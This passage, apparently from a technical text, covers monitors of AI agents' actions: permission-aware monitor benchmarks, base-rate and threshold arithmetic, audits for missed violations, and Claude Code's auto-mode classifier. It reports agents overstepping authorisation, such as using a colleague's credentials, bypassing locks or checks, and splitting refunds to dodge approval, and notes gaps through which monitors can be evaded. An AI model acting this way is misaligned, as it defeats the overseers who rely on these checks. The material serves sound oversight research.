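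In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether monitors base their verdicts on the authorisation or on the action. They wrote 50 scenarios, each with one fixed operation, such as a payment or a software release, and four contexts that differ only in the evidence about permission. The operation is permitted in two of the contexts, often by different routes, such as a direct grant and an accepted handover from a colleague. It is forbidden in the other two, for example because someone has withdrawn the grant.

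Three people with security expertise labelled the 200 contexts independently, and all three agreed on 186. Ten scenarios were used for development, leaving 40 scenarios, or 160 inputs, for the test. A monitor that always gives the same answer never gets a whole scenario right, as with the pairs of rules that Nagarajan and colleagues used.

If the monitor answered "allow", the software carried out the operation in a test environment. Any other answer blocked it. When their software couldn't parse an answer, Jing and colleagues counted it as unusable and kept it in every total. Even when such an answer blocked a forbidden operation, they did not count it as a correct denial.

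The table shows the eight configurations they compared. The last column adds up their results for individual scenarios and treats unusable answers as wrong.

| Monitor | Forbidden operations carried out, of 80 | Lawful operations carried out, of 80 | Unusable answers, of 160 | Scenarios with all four right, of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, with reasoning | 0 | 80 | 0 | 40 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0 | 80 | 0 | 40 |
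| Qwen3.5-9B | 6 | 65 | 0 | 25 |
| NeMo Guardrails, using Qwen3.5-9B | 14 | 72 | 0 | 24 |
| Granite Guardian | 17 | 69 | 0 | 20 |
| Qwen3Guard | 72 | 80 | 0 | 3 |
| Nemotron | 58 | 76 | 12 | 2 |
| PolicyGuard-4B | 47 | 46 | 67 | 0 |

Random guessing would get all four contexts right in 2.5 scenarios on average, so the bottom three did no better than chance. Qwen3Guard, which Jing and colleagues included as a control, classifies content by fixed categories of harm and cannot apply a policy about permission. PolicyGuard-4B, Wen and colleagues' monitor, gave 93 usable answers, all of them "allow". It was trained on traces of web agents, and Jing and colleagues had to adapt its input to a single proposed action, so this test was far outside its training.

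The same model can also give very different results depending on how a developer asks for its verdict. Jing and colleagues tried four interfaces with Qwen3.5-9B. "Direct" asks only for a decision. "Structured" also asks for the policy's requirements, the findings and the supporting evidence. "Schema" uses the structured prompt but forces the output into a valid format. The last row is a yes-or-no check from NeMo Guardrails, with a shared prompt instead of the one in the table above.

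| Interface | Forbidden operations carried out, of 80 | Lawful operations carried out, of 80 | Unusable answers, of 160 | Scenarios with all four right, of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 5 | 60 | 0 | 22 |
| Structured | 0 | 10 | 125 | 0 |
| Schema | 0 | 71 | 0 | 34 |
| NeMo self-check | 43 | 80 | 1 | 11 |

The structured interface prevented all 80 forbidden operations, but it denied only 22 of them. The other 58 failed because the model's output was malformed, so counting only prevented violations would make the interface look perfect. Using a schema to force a valid format fixed this but also changed some verdicts. Compared with the direct interface, the schema version carried out 13 more lawful operations and lost two, including a $75 refund under a valid delegation of up to $100.

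The schema version blocked every forbidden operation partly by luck. It let through six, none and three of them when Jing and colleagues repeated the test three times with random sampling. The larger Qwen3.5-27B, without its reasoning step, let none through but refused five or six lawful operations each time.

A second part of the study used 1,594 requests from public examples for OpenFGA and Cedar, two systems in which administrators write permissions as formal rules. The systems supplied the correct answers. On the 1,215 test requests, Qwen3.5-27B was right 99.1% of the time, gpt-oss-safeguard 84.2% and Qwen3.5-9B 69.4%. The set contains 24 pairs in which the same request is allowed in one state of the records and forbidden in the other. Qwen3.5-27B judged both cases correctly in 23 pairs, gpt-oss-safeguard in 20 and Qwen3.5-9B in 4, fewer than the 6 expected from guessing.

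When Qwen3.5-27B was the only monitor, it wrongly approved one request, letting a user view a folder because he owned a document inside it. Requiring a second monitor, gpt-oss-safeguard, to agree removed that error but also blocked 171 lawful requests.

The study shows that a good model can apply a permission once it has the relevant evidence, but not that it can find that evidence, because each input sets out the policy, the request and the facts about permission for a single decision. In a real run, the user's consent may be half a sentence in a conversation of 200 messages. Anthropic reports that most of the misses it examined in its own classifier came from misjudging whether the user's consent covered the action. The study's labels may also be more clear-cut than they would be for real cases, since the annotators saw all four contexts of a scenario side by side.

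### When the log records the approval

If the shop records each approval as an event with fields for the giver, action, target, limits and expiry, a rule-based monitor can check every part. A proposed refund r at time t is authorised if the log contains an approval g for which all of these hold:

`entitled(giver(g), r) ∧ covers(g, r) ∧ start(g) ≤ t < end(g) ∧ ¬withdrawn(g, t) ∧ uses(g, t) < limit(g)`

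Suppose the manager approves one refund of up to $140 on order 5512, valid from 10:00 to 18:00. At 11:00 the agent requests the refund. The manager is on the list of people who may approve refunds, the order and amount match, the time is within the limits, nobody has withdrawn the approval and the agent has not used it. The monitor allows the refund and records one use. If the agent requests the same refund again at 11:05, the last condition fails because the approval has already been used. Checking the $75 refund that Qwen3.5-9B refused only requires comparing 75 with 100.

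An approval must apply to only one action. In *Deny Without Disabling* (2026), a model selects the action, and the surrounding software then checks that the permission applies to that action, because a model can state a permission correctly and still apply it to the wrong one. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similarly narrow approval. When a reviewer model has refused an action in Codex, the user can approve that exact action for one retry in the same context. The approval doesn't cover similar actions, and the reviewer can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

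The shop also has to keep these records current by removing a manager from the list when she leaves and entering every withdrawal promptly.

### When permission exists only in conversation

Most users of a coding agent give or withhold approval informally, with phrases such as "go ahead", "not that one" or "actually, leave it for now", and a learned monitor has to determine what each phrase covers. It must connect "that one" to a file or an order, and detect when a later message withdraws an earlier one. It must also distinguish questions from instructions. For example, Anthropic instructs its classifier to read "can we fix this?" as a question that does not authorise any change.

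The log records which account sent each message, so the monitor does not have to infer the speaker from the text. A fixed list can specify what that person may approve. The model then has to judge only what the consent covers and how long it lasts.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes the reviewer model in Codex, which weighs the user's intent along with the risk. It approves some risky actions if the user explicitly asked for them. On artificial cases of overeager behaviour, it refused 90.3% of the actions it should have refused. Missing nearly a tenth is too many for the shop's large refunds, because a recorded approval would show exactly whether each refund was authorised.

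### What structured approvals cost

If every consequential action required a structured approval, most questions of consent could be settled by comparing fields, but people would have to give the approvals. In an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, Trębacz and colleagues count 720 actions in 10,000 that would have interrupted the user for approval.

Trębacz and colleagues report that users faced with so many interruptions switch off the restrictions altogether or approve commands they don't understand. A sizable minority at OpenAI had allowed every command that begins with `python`, which can run almost any program. The log then contains a valid authorisation for nearly every action, so a rule-based monitor will accept it.

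Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts and describes fatigue that makes people stop paying attention. The high acceptance rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests may deserve approval. OpenAI's reviewer model, which isn't subject to fatigue, approved 99.1% of the requests it received. But if people approve nearly every prompt, the prompts interrupt them often and rarely change what happens.

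Some evidence suggests that agents exceed their authorisation less often when they consult the user. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, they did so in 14.0% of the runs where they consulted the user before finishing and in 21.6% of the others. The odds were still 40% lower after adjustment for the model, framework, reasoning effort and field of work. This is a correlation, and agents may have chosen to ask in tasks where the limits were easier to notice. Real users would probably also provide less protection than the simulated user in the experiment, which always replied, never tired and refused every unauthorised proposal.

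The work of approving actions depends mainly on how many need approval. If the shop pays 200 refunds a day and ten exceed $100, the manager has ten requests to read, each with an order number and an amount. That is little work for a rule that a program can check exactly. A coding agent's user would face far more requests, many of them about commands the user can't easily judge. In that case, it makes more sense to require structured approvals only for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting shared branches, and to rely on standing grants and a learned monitor for the rest.

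The shop can further reduce the manager's work by letting the manager answer related requests together. *ZeroGate* (2026) permits this only if each effect keeps its own approval, so that the group's label cannot be used to authorise an extra action. For the two broken lamps, one form could have listed $140 on order 7301 and $120 on order 7302. The manager would have answered once, the log would have recorded two approvals, and event 6 would have complied with Rule 1.

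## False alarms and missed violations

People who review a monitor's flags need to know how many are actual violations. They can't work this out from published error rates alone, because it also depends on how rare violations are.

Suppose the shop has grown, and its agents now take 100,000 actions a day, of which 20 break a rule. The monitor catches 90% of the violations and flags 1% of the compliant actions:

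| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Compliant actions | 1,000 | 98,980 | 99,980 |
| Total | 1,018 | 98,982 | 100,000 |

Each measure is one number in this table divided by another:

- The base rate is the share of all actions that are violations, 20/100,000 or 0.02%.
- Recall is the share of violations that the monitor flags, 18/20 or 90%.
- The miss rate is the share of violations that it passes, 2/20 or 10%.
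- The false-positive rate is the share of compliant actions that it flags, 1,000/99,980 or 1%.
- Precision is the share of flags that are real violations, 18/1,018 or 1.8%.

People often confuse the false-positive rate with the share of flags that are false. Here the false-positive rate is 1%, yet 98% of the flags are false. Accuracy isn't a useful measure here either, because a monitor that never flagged anything would be right on 99.98% of actions, while this one is right on 99.0%.

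### Precision and the base rate

Call the base rate b, recall r and the false-positive rate f. Flagged violations then make up b × r of all actions, and flagged compliant actions make up (1 − b) × f. Precision is the first quantity divided by the sum of both:

`precision = b·r / (b·r + (1 − b)·f)`

This is Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence changes a probability. Before the monitor checks an action, the probability that it is a violation is b, or 0.02%. After a flag, the probability is 0.00018/(0.00018 + 0.009998), or 1.8%, which is almost 90 times as high but still low.

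Better recall would barely improve precision, which would rise only to 2.0% if the monitor caught all 20 violations. If it caught 18, it could raise no more than 18 false alarms to reach 50% precision, a false-positive rate of about 0.018% (18/99,980). A rule-based monitor for Rule 1 might achieve this rate, because its false alarms come mostly from approvals that nobody logged. PolicyGuard-4B's rate was far higher, at between 1 and 2% of compliant pairs in its own test.

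The problem doesn't show up in benchmarks because violations are common in them. If 42.4% of cases were violations, as in PolicyGuardBench, the shop's monitor would have a precision of 98.5%. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, found that attacks or anomalies made up 16 to 86% of the test cases in eleven evaluations, none of which varied that share. Their own detector had an AUC of 0.879, but they found that its precision would be 7.6% if 2% of sessions were attacks, or about 12 false alarms for each correct one.

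*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports a precision of at least 97% for a detector of failed runs, on test data in which 87% of the runs had failed. The detector had a recall of 63% and a false-positive rate of 10%. At those same rates, its precision would fall to 25% if one run in 20 failed and to 6% if one in 100 did.

The formula also holds only if recall and the false-positive rate stay the same outside the test, and they may not. Abbasi and colleagues changed only the share of hard cases among the harmless sessions, and precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%. A shop whose customers often ask for unusual but legitimate refunds should expect more false alarms than in a benchmark test.

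### Choosing a threshold

Most learned monitors can produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the monitor flags the behaviour. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold, and the area under it is the AUC.

The curve runs from a monitor that flags nothing, where recall and the false-alarm rate are both 0, to one that flags everything, where both are 100%. Flagging actions at random gives a straight line between these ends. A useful monitor lies above the line, and a change that raises recall is an improvement only if it beats flagging a few more actions at random.

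*SafetyDrift* (2026), a paper on predicting agents' violations, reports a change to a language model judge that did no better than flagging extra traces at random. The original judge caught 52.6% of violations and flagged 38.2% of safe traces. Given a window of three steps as context, it caught 57.9% of violations but flagged 47.1% of safe traces. Also flagging a random seventh of the traces that the original judge had passed would have produced the same number of false alarms and caught about 59% of violations. That difference is small enough to be chance, but the added context clearly did not make the judge better at telling violations from safe traces.

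If the shop can put a price on both kinds of error, it can choose the threshold with the lowest expected cost. Over N actions, that cost is:

`N × [ b·(1 − r)·(cost of a miss) + (1 − b)·f·(cost of a false alarm) ]`

The table below applies this to four invented thresholds, assuming that a false alarm takes $5 of an employee's time.

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Missed violations | False alarms | Daily cost if a miss costs $100 | Daily cost if a miss costs $1,000 |
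|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 30% | 0.01% | 14 | 10 | $1,450 | $14,050 |
| High | 60% | 0.1% | 8 | 100 | $1,300 | $8,500 |
| Medium | 90% | 1% | 2 | 1,000 | $5,200 | $7,000 |
| Low | 95% | 5% | 1 | 5,000 | $25,100 | $26,000 |

The high threshold is cheapest if each miss costs $100, and the medium threshold is cheapest if each miss costs $1,000. Without a monitor, the 20 violations would cost $2,000 a day at $100 per miss, or $20,000 a day at $1,000 per miss. At $100 per miss, the medium threshold therefore costs more than having no monitor.

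The same reasoning applies to a single action, which is worth flagging when the probability that it is a violation is greater than the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a missed violation. If a false alarm costs $5 and a missed violation costs $1,000, that threshold is about 0.5%. The calculation needs probabilities that match real frequencies, but a monitor trained on data where nearly half the cases are violations will usually give probabilities that are far too high.

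Some missed violations are hard to value in money, such as a leak of one customer's address to another. The shop can then set a limit on false alarms and look for the highest recall within it. Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson approach, after Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who proved in 1933 which test is the best possible. In this setting, that test flags a case when the evidence is sufficiently more probable under a violation than under compliance. Nobody knows those probabilities exactly for an agent's actions, but the shop can still set its threshold using traffic known to be compliant. If its staff can check 100 false alarms a day, the limit is a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and the best of the four thresholds is the high one, with a recall of 60%.

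Review capacity usually determines the threshold, according to *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), and *Structural Baselines* likewise recommends choosing it by the number of alerts a team can handle. Staying within that number may be impossible if the monitor gives only a few different scores. Suppose a language model scores suspicion from 1 to 10 and gives a 10 to 0.5% of compliant actions. Every threshold that flags anything then produces at least 500 false alarms a day, and the shop needs finer scores or a different monitor.

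Fixing the false-positive rate also makes it easier to compare monitors. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, Raghav (2026) studied agents that another agent pressed to reveal a secret. He trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, and set its threshold to flag 5% of harmless model calls. The probe caught 82% of the calls that leaked the secret, while an untrained text monitor with a similar false-positive rate caught 26%. A simple word-based classifier trained on the same calls did almost as well as the probe, so most of the difference came from training.

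### Actions, sessions and days

Readers can't interpret an error rate without knowing whether it is measured per action or per session. At ten actions per session, the shop's 100,000 agent actions come from 10,000 sessions. If each compliant action independently has a 1% chance of causing a false alarm, 9.6% of compliant sessions would contain at least one. The same monitor therefore has a false-positive rate almost ten times as high per session as per action.

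Precision changes much less, because the base rate is also higher for larger units. If the 20 violations fall in different sessions, 0.2% of sessions contain one. The monitor flags about 18 of these sessions and about 950 others, so precision per session is still about 2%.

False alarms are rarely independent, however. An unusual request may cause several in the same session. If the 1,000 false alarms filled 100 sessions completely, a reviewer would have only about 118 sessions to read, and 15% of them would contain a violation. Two monitors with the same false alarm rate per action can therefore create very different amounts of work for reviewers.

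Recall also depends on whether it is measured per violation or per session. If a monitor has a 50% chance of catching each violation and its errors are independent, it has an 87.5% chance of flagging a session that contains three. This is enough if a reviewer reads the session afterwards, but not if the monitor has to block each refund that breaks the rules.

The unit used to measure false alarms matters most when a flag stops the run. Raghav's probe flagged only 5% of harmless calls, but an episode contains many calls, and Raghav found that halting on any alarm would stop most harmless episodes. The share of days with a false alarm is useless to the shop's staff because their monitor raises one every day. They need the number of alarms per day instead.

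### Axelsson's argument

The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson applied this arithmetic to intrusion detection in 2000. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argues from four premises:

1. Intrusions are a tiny share of what a detector reads. Axelsson imagined a small computer installation that logs a million records a day and suffers two attempted intrusions, each of which affects ten records. That makes 2 records in 100,000, a tenth of the shop's base rate.
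2. When the base rate is this low, precision depends mostly on the false-positive rate. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, precision is about two thirds if the detector catches every intrusion and still 58% if it catches only 70%. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, it is about 2% even with perfect recall.
3. People stop responding to alarms that are mostly false. Axelsson thought that most operators would have lost faith in a system well before half of its alarms were false.
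4. Existing detectors have false-positive rates far above 1 in 100,000.

He concluded that a detector's usefulness depends less on how well it recognises intrusions than on how rarely it flags anything else.

The premise about precision is arithmetic, but the others are empirical, and Axelsson was open about their weaknesses. His base rate was an educated guess. He had no experiments on how security staff react to false alarms, so he relied on studies of power stations, paper mills and other industrial plants. Existing anomaly detectors based on descriptive statistics had false-positive rates at least ten times too high, though a few other systems came close to what he required. He added that proving detectors could not meet the standard would take as much work as proving they could.

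Anyone answering this argument therefore has to deny that violations are rare or that false alarms do serious harm, or else find a way to improve precision before a person sees the alarm.

### How common are violations?

If 30% of actions broke a rule, a rate as high as some tests of agents report, the shop's monitor would have a precision of 97.5%.

In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran twelve coding agents on 89 programming tasks under three levels of restriction. At the strictest level, the agents could reach only approved web domains, could write only to a small set of folders and had no administrator rights. The operating system enforced these limits. Every agent's completion rate was 7 to 18 percentage points lower than without restrictions.

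Of the 2,051 strictest-level runs with complete records, 675 (33%) contained at least one action that the restrictions blocked. These runs contained 5,800 blocked actions, 90.5% of which were attempts to reach the network. Agents that met a blocked domain averaged 10.5 such attempts, partly because software such as package installers retries automatically. Counting actions instead of runs would therefore make the agents look far worse.

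The 33% is best read as the share of runs in which a monitor would have had something to stop. These figures do not measure how often agents knowingly break rules, because nobody told the agents about the restrictions, which they met only as error messages. The operating system also stopped every counted action, so all of them were attempted violations by the shop's convention, which counts a blocked refund as an attempt.

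The rate also depended heavily on the task. Davidovich and colleagues found blocked actions in 14% of runs where the task's standard solution still worked under the restrictions, 52% where it didn't but another permitted solution existed, and 68% where no permitted solution existed.

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on knowing violations. It has 97 workplace scenarios in which an agent cannot both reach its goal and keep a rule. When the rule was in an internal document, agents broke it in 32.2% of cases, and in 43.6% when the researchers made them more persistent. In 98.3% of the violations, the agent had already seen the text of the rule. When the user stated the same rule directly, agents broke it in only 8.5% of cases. *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that act for patients, found a similar pattern. Of the runs in which the agent had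 read the rules on consent, 29% still contained a breach of permission.

These numbers are high partly because the researchers chose situations where violations are likely. An ordinary customer request, such as a $40 refund for a broken lamp, creates no conflict between the agent's goal and its rules. Most users also don't leave their agent to handle a conflict alone when they could resolve it by answering a question.

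This effect persists in realistic settings. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took 100 real coding sessions and had a language model continue each one towards a chosen situation. Across three coding models and three situations, the behaviour they were looking for appeared in 1% to 94% of sessions, and the situation mattered more than the model. When the agent's own credentials failed and a colleague's were in a nearby file, the agents used the colleague's in 1 to 6 of 100 sessions. In another situation, the agents bypassed a lock that protected a file from changes. After the researchers added an explicit prohibition to CLAUDE.md, two of the models stopped completely, but Kimi K3 continued.

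A test result can still help estimate the base rate if the organisation knows how often the tested situation arises. If one session in 1,000 puts the goal in conflict with a rule, and the agent breaks the rule in 40% of those, such conflicts cause violations in 0.04% of sessions. The shop would need its own traces to estimate that frequency. Studies of real use also find violations. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analysed 20,574 developer sessions and found that breaches of developers' constraints made up a growing share of the problems, even as problems became rarer overall.

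Violations may be common for some rules and very rare for others. The airline agents broke the rule against writing to a customer and calling a tool in the same message so often that almost any monitor would have high precision on it. Axelsson's argument still applies in the long run. Once the shop notices that a third of its large refunds lack approval, it will change the refund tool or the agent's instructions. The base rate of violations will then fall, which will lower the precision of the same monitor.

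### Cheap alarms and evidence in stages

Axelsson assumed that a busy security officer has to investigate every alarm. If a manager can dismiss a false alarm by comparing two order numbers in 30 seconds, 1,000 false alarms take a little over eight hours. If each takes ten minutes, they take about 167 hours. An alarm can also trigger a milder response than an investigation, such as a request that the agent get approval before it continues. This is a reasonable use for a monitor with low precision if the interruption does little damage.

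But false alarms do little harm only while people read alerts properly. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, point to computer security, where analysts receive thousands of alerts a day and routinely miss important signals, and 71% of staff in security operations centres experience burnout. A manager who has dismissed 50 false alarms in a row may dismiss the real one too, and the violation is then missed even though it was correctly flagged.

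The most convincing response to the problem of false alarms is to gather evidence in stages. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* accepts that acting on every signal is too costly when few users are intruders, and proposes waiting before responding. An organisation can also run a second, more careful check on whatever the first check flags.

Suppose the shop's second check has the same 90% recall and 1% false-positive rate as the first, and its errors are independent of the first's. It then flags about 16 of the 18 real violations and about 10 of the 1,000 false alarms flagged by the first check. Precision rises from 1.8% to 62%, while recall falls from 90% to 81%.

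The benefit of the second check depends mostly on its independence from the first. Both checks would make the same mistake about a telephone approval that nobody logged. If the second check dismissed only half of the false alarms, precision would be about 3%. The second check therefore helps most when it uses evidence that the first did not have, such as the telephone records or an answer from the manager.

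### Snowflake's 610 flagged sessions

The data-software company Snowflake published an account in October 2026 of how such a review turned out. Its detector reads agents' traces and looks for misuse that threatens computer security. The company reviewed 610 sessions that the detector had flagged in a fixed set of internal data:

| Result of the review | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 |
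| Candidate detection | 2 |
| More context needed | 26 |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 |

Counting only the confirmed cases, precision was 3.4%. If all the candidate and unresolved cases were also real, it would be 8.0%. Most false alarms came from legitimate work that resembled an attack, such as defensive security reviews and permission checks. This fits Axelsson's argument, since the detector was built to find something rare in a company whose engineers do a lot of similar-looking work.

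Snowflake published these results from its own data to introduce a product, and nobody outside the company has reported checking the labels. Snowflake warns that the results do not measure accuracy in production, because the detector selected the sessions, the reviewers applied a conservative standard and 26 cases remained unresolved. The confirmed cases include blocked attempts and misuse directed by users, so not all of them are violations by an agent in the sense used here.

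The review gives no information about missed violations, because it covered only sessions the detector had flagged. The 21 confirmed cases might be all that existed, or the unreviewed sessions might have contained 2,000 more. The account also doesn't give the total number of sessions, which is needed to calculate the false-positive rate.

Another account by Snowflake describes a two-stage version of the system. In a trial with about 12,000 traces from engineering staff, it flagged three people. The company confirmed one case, in which an agent had ended a process for every user of a shared workspace. The other two people were doing ordinary software development. In a separate trial with security testers, the system at first found risky activity by every participant but raised no alerts once it took their authorisation into account. Checking authorisation evidently removes many false alarms,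 but the system could then miss a violation if a tester exceeded the authorised scope in a way it did not recognise.

In this second account, three language models also reread every trace, including those the system had passed, and people reviewed the cases where the models disagreed. This is a sensible way to look for missed violations, but Snowflake does not report how many this method found. It would also overlook any violation that all three models classified as harmless.

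False alarms, unlike missed violations, produce alerts that researchers can study. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues that researchers should analyse false alarms as thoroughly as correct detections.

### Estimating missed violations

To estimate misses, someone has to read cases that the monitor passed. Reports from staff and customers are a useful start, but they cover only what people noticed. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI said that its internal monitor of coding agents flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately. This is reassuring about visible problems but gives little evidence about violations that no employee spotted.

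A random sample avoids this bias because every unflagged case has the same chance of selection, but the sample must be large when violations are rare. The shop's monitor passes 98,982 actions a day, two of which are violations. An auditor would have to read about 77,000 of the passed actions, or 78%, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one violation.

Finding no violations in a small sample is weak evidence that violations are rare. If an auditor reads n randomly chosen cases and finds none, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. This "rule of three" works because, if the true rate were 3/n, a sample of n cases would contain no violations only about 5% of the time. In *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of agents, there were 268 episodes where someone had denied permission for an action. No agent took the denied action, but the true rate could still be up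 to 1.41% by a slightly more cautious formula. For a single family of models, with about 54 episodes, the upper limit was 6.64%.

Suppose the shop reads 1,000 unflagged actions and finds no violations. The violation rate among unflagged actions could still be as high as 0.3%, or about 300 missed violations a day. Since the monitor catches 18, its recall could be between about 6% and 100%. To show with 95% confidence that recall is above 50%, the auditor would need to read about 15,000 unflagged actions without finding a violation, which would take 250 hours at a minute each.

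In a sample of 15,000 actions, an auditor who wrongly calls one compliant action in 1,000 a violation would report about 15 misses even if the monitor had missed nothing. A second person should therefore check every apparent miss before the shop includes it in an estimate.

The shop can save most of this effort by sampling where violations are possible. Only refunds above $100 can break Rule 1. If the monitor passed 500 of them in a day, an employee can check all 500 and find every violation it missed, as long as the records are complete. For Rule 4, the shop could read a larger share of the replies that scored just below the threshold and a smaller share of the rest. It must then weight the results. If it reads one in ten of the replies near the threshold and one in 1,000 of the others, each miss in the first group counts as ten and each miss in the second counts as 1,000.

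The shop could also plant test violations and count how many the monitor catches. If the monitor caught 90 of 100, its recall on such cases would probably lie between 83 and 94%. This takes far less reading than a random audit, but the result applies only to violations like the planted ones. People can plant only the violations they think of, so the shop still needs a random sample to find the others.

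## Combining rules and learned monitors

The shop can check Rules 1 and 2 with a program, but Rule 4 and part of Rule 3 need a person or a learned monitor. So the shop will run both kinds of monitor and must decide which events each one checks and which verdict counts when they disagree.

### The two kinds side by side

| Property | Rule-based monitor | Learned monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Catches every violation of the formal rule, if the records are complete and true and the agent can't alter the monitor | None; a published miss rate applies to the cases in that test |
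| Reach | Facts that the log records, such as amounts and order numbers | Also the meaning of text, such as a promise or half a sentence of consent |
| Cost | Staff time to write and review each rule, then almost nothing per check | A prompt or thousands of labels, then computation for every check |
| Explanation | The rule and the event that broke it | A written reason, which may not be what produced the verdict |
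| Response to a new rule | Waits until somebody has formalised and tested it | Accepts the text immediately, with unknown accuracy |
| Typical failure | The same mistake every time the same gap comes up | Irregular mistakes, often about actions that look reasonable |

FORGE took less than a millisecond per decision, while Claude Sonnet 4 took about 1.2 seconds to check one trace against one rule in the test by Wen and colleagues. At that speed, checking the shop's 100,000 daily actions against a single rule would take about 33 hours of model time.

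The monitors' typical failures matter more. Suppose the agent owes a customer $140 and the manager is away, so it pays her $70 twice. Neither refund is above $100, so the automaton for Rule 1 passes both. It will pass every such pair until somebody changes the rule to add up the refunds on an order. A learned monitor with the policy in its prompt might detect on some runs that the agent split the payment to avoid asking for approval, and miss it on others. The automaton's mistake is easier to repair, because one rule change fixes it for all future runs and the shop can run the new rule on old traces to find past cases.

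### Whose verdict counts

A formal rule can often show that an action should be blocked, but not that it should be allowed. If the agent requests a $120 refund without approval, it is about to break Rule 1, so the program should block the request regardless of a language model's output. If the manager approved the refund, the agent has kept Rule 1, but the email that goes with the refund may still contain an unreasonable promise. The shop should therefore treat a block by a formal rule as final and send actions that pass to the next check. Order lookups can skip the learned monitor because none of the four rules restricts them.

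If the learned monitor could overrule a formal block, the formal rules would lose their guarantee, which is the main reason to write them. When a formal rule blocks too much, as the draft of Rule 3 did with emails to the warehouse, a person should amend the rule.

When two monitors check the same case, blocking only if both flag it reduces false alarms but misses more violations. Blocking if either flags it has the opposite effect.

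### How auto mode sorts an agent's actions

Claude Code's auto mode is a detailed public example of this division of work. It decides automatically whether to approve the agent's actions, instead of asking the user. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), it became the default for new sessions on several subscription plans on 14 August 2026. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes it as the built-in starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283.

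Anthropic's auto mode sorts tool calls into three tiers. The first covers calls to a fixed list of tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, and calls permitted by the user's own allow rules. These calls run without further checks. Auto mode ignores allow rules that would let the agent run arbitrary code, because they would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier. Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026, with 5% allowing any command and another 43% allowing interpreters such as `python`, which can do nearly as much.

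The second tier covers edits to files inside the project directory. These also run unchecked, because checking them would slow down routine coding and a developer can review them later in the version history.

Everything else goes to the third tier, a learned monitor that Anthropic calls the transcript classifier. This includes shell commands, web requests, changes to files elsewhere and the creation of subagents, which are further agents that take on part of a task. The classifier is a language model with a fixed prompt and three parts that users can edit:

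- The environment, meaning the domains, storage and code repositories that count as the user's own. By default, this is only the current repository.
- More than twenty block rules, such as those against destroying data, disabling logs, running untrusted code and bypassing review.
- Exceptions for harmless actions that match a block rule, such as installing a software package that the project already lists.

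The prompt tells the classifier to judge an action by its real effect, whatever its wording. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier should evaluate what the script does. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent met a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. In another, a check stopped a deployment and the agent tried again with an option that skips the check.

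These block rules are written in ordinary language, so they carry no guarantee. Even the hard blocks depend on the language model recognising that an action falls under one.

### What the classifier reads

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's messages so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action with a claim such as "the user implicitly approved this earlier". It also removes tool results, because an attacker's instructions usually enter through them. If a file contains an instruction for the agent to send its passwords to a website, the classifier never reads the file, but it can still recognise that the user didn't ask for the transfer.

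In Anthropic's tests, adding the agent's messages and the tool results to the classifier's input made it worse at catching overeager actions. Leaving out the user's messages along with these gave the lowest miss rate, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

Leaving out tool results removes information the classifier sometimes needs. If the agent cancels job abc123 and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't determine who owns the job, or whether the agent found it in a query or invented it. Anthropic has since added back some facts that its own software collects. For instance, the classifier receives the current state of the repository before a command that could discard uncommitted work, and the destination's visibility (public or private) before a push.

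The agent still reads tool results, so a separate detector scans them first and adds a warning if the text looks like an attempt to redirect the agent. An attack has to evade that detector, redirect the agent, and produce a tool call that the classifier accepts.

### How errors multiply across two stages

The classifier works in two stages. The first outputs yes or no in a single token and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, the second stage processes the same input and writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Auto mode blocks an action only if both stages flag it.

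| Test set | Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic employees | False-positive rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Call the first stage's recall r₁ and its false-positive rate f₁. Let r₂ be the share of correctly flagged violations that the second stage also flags, and f₂ the share of false alarms that it repeats. For the two stages together:

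`recall = r₁ × r₂`

`false-positive rate = f₁ × f₂`

We can calculate the second stage's performance from the published rates. For false alarms, f₂ is 0.4/8.5, or 4.7%. Out of 10,000 calls, the first stage flags 850 and the second clears 810, leaving 40. For the overeager actions, r₂ is 83/93.4, or about 89%, so the second stage releases one in nine of the dangerous actions the first stage caught. On the artificial leaks, it releases only about one in 25.

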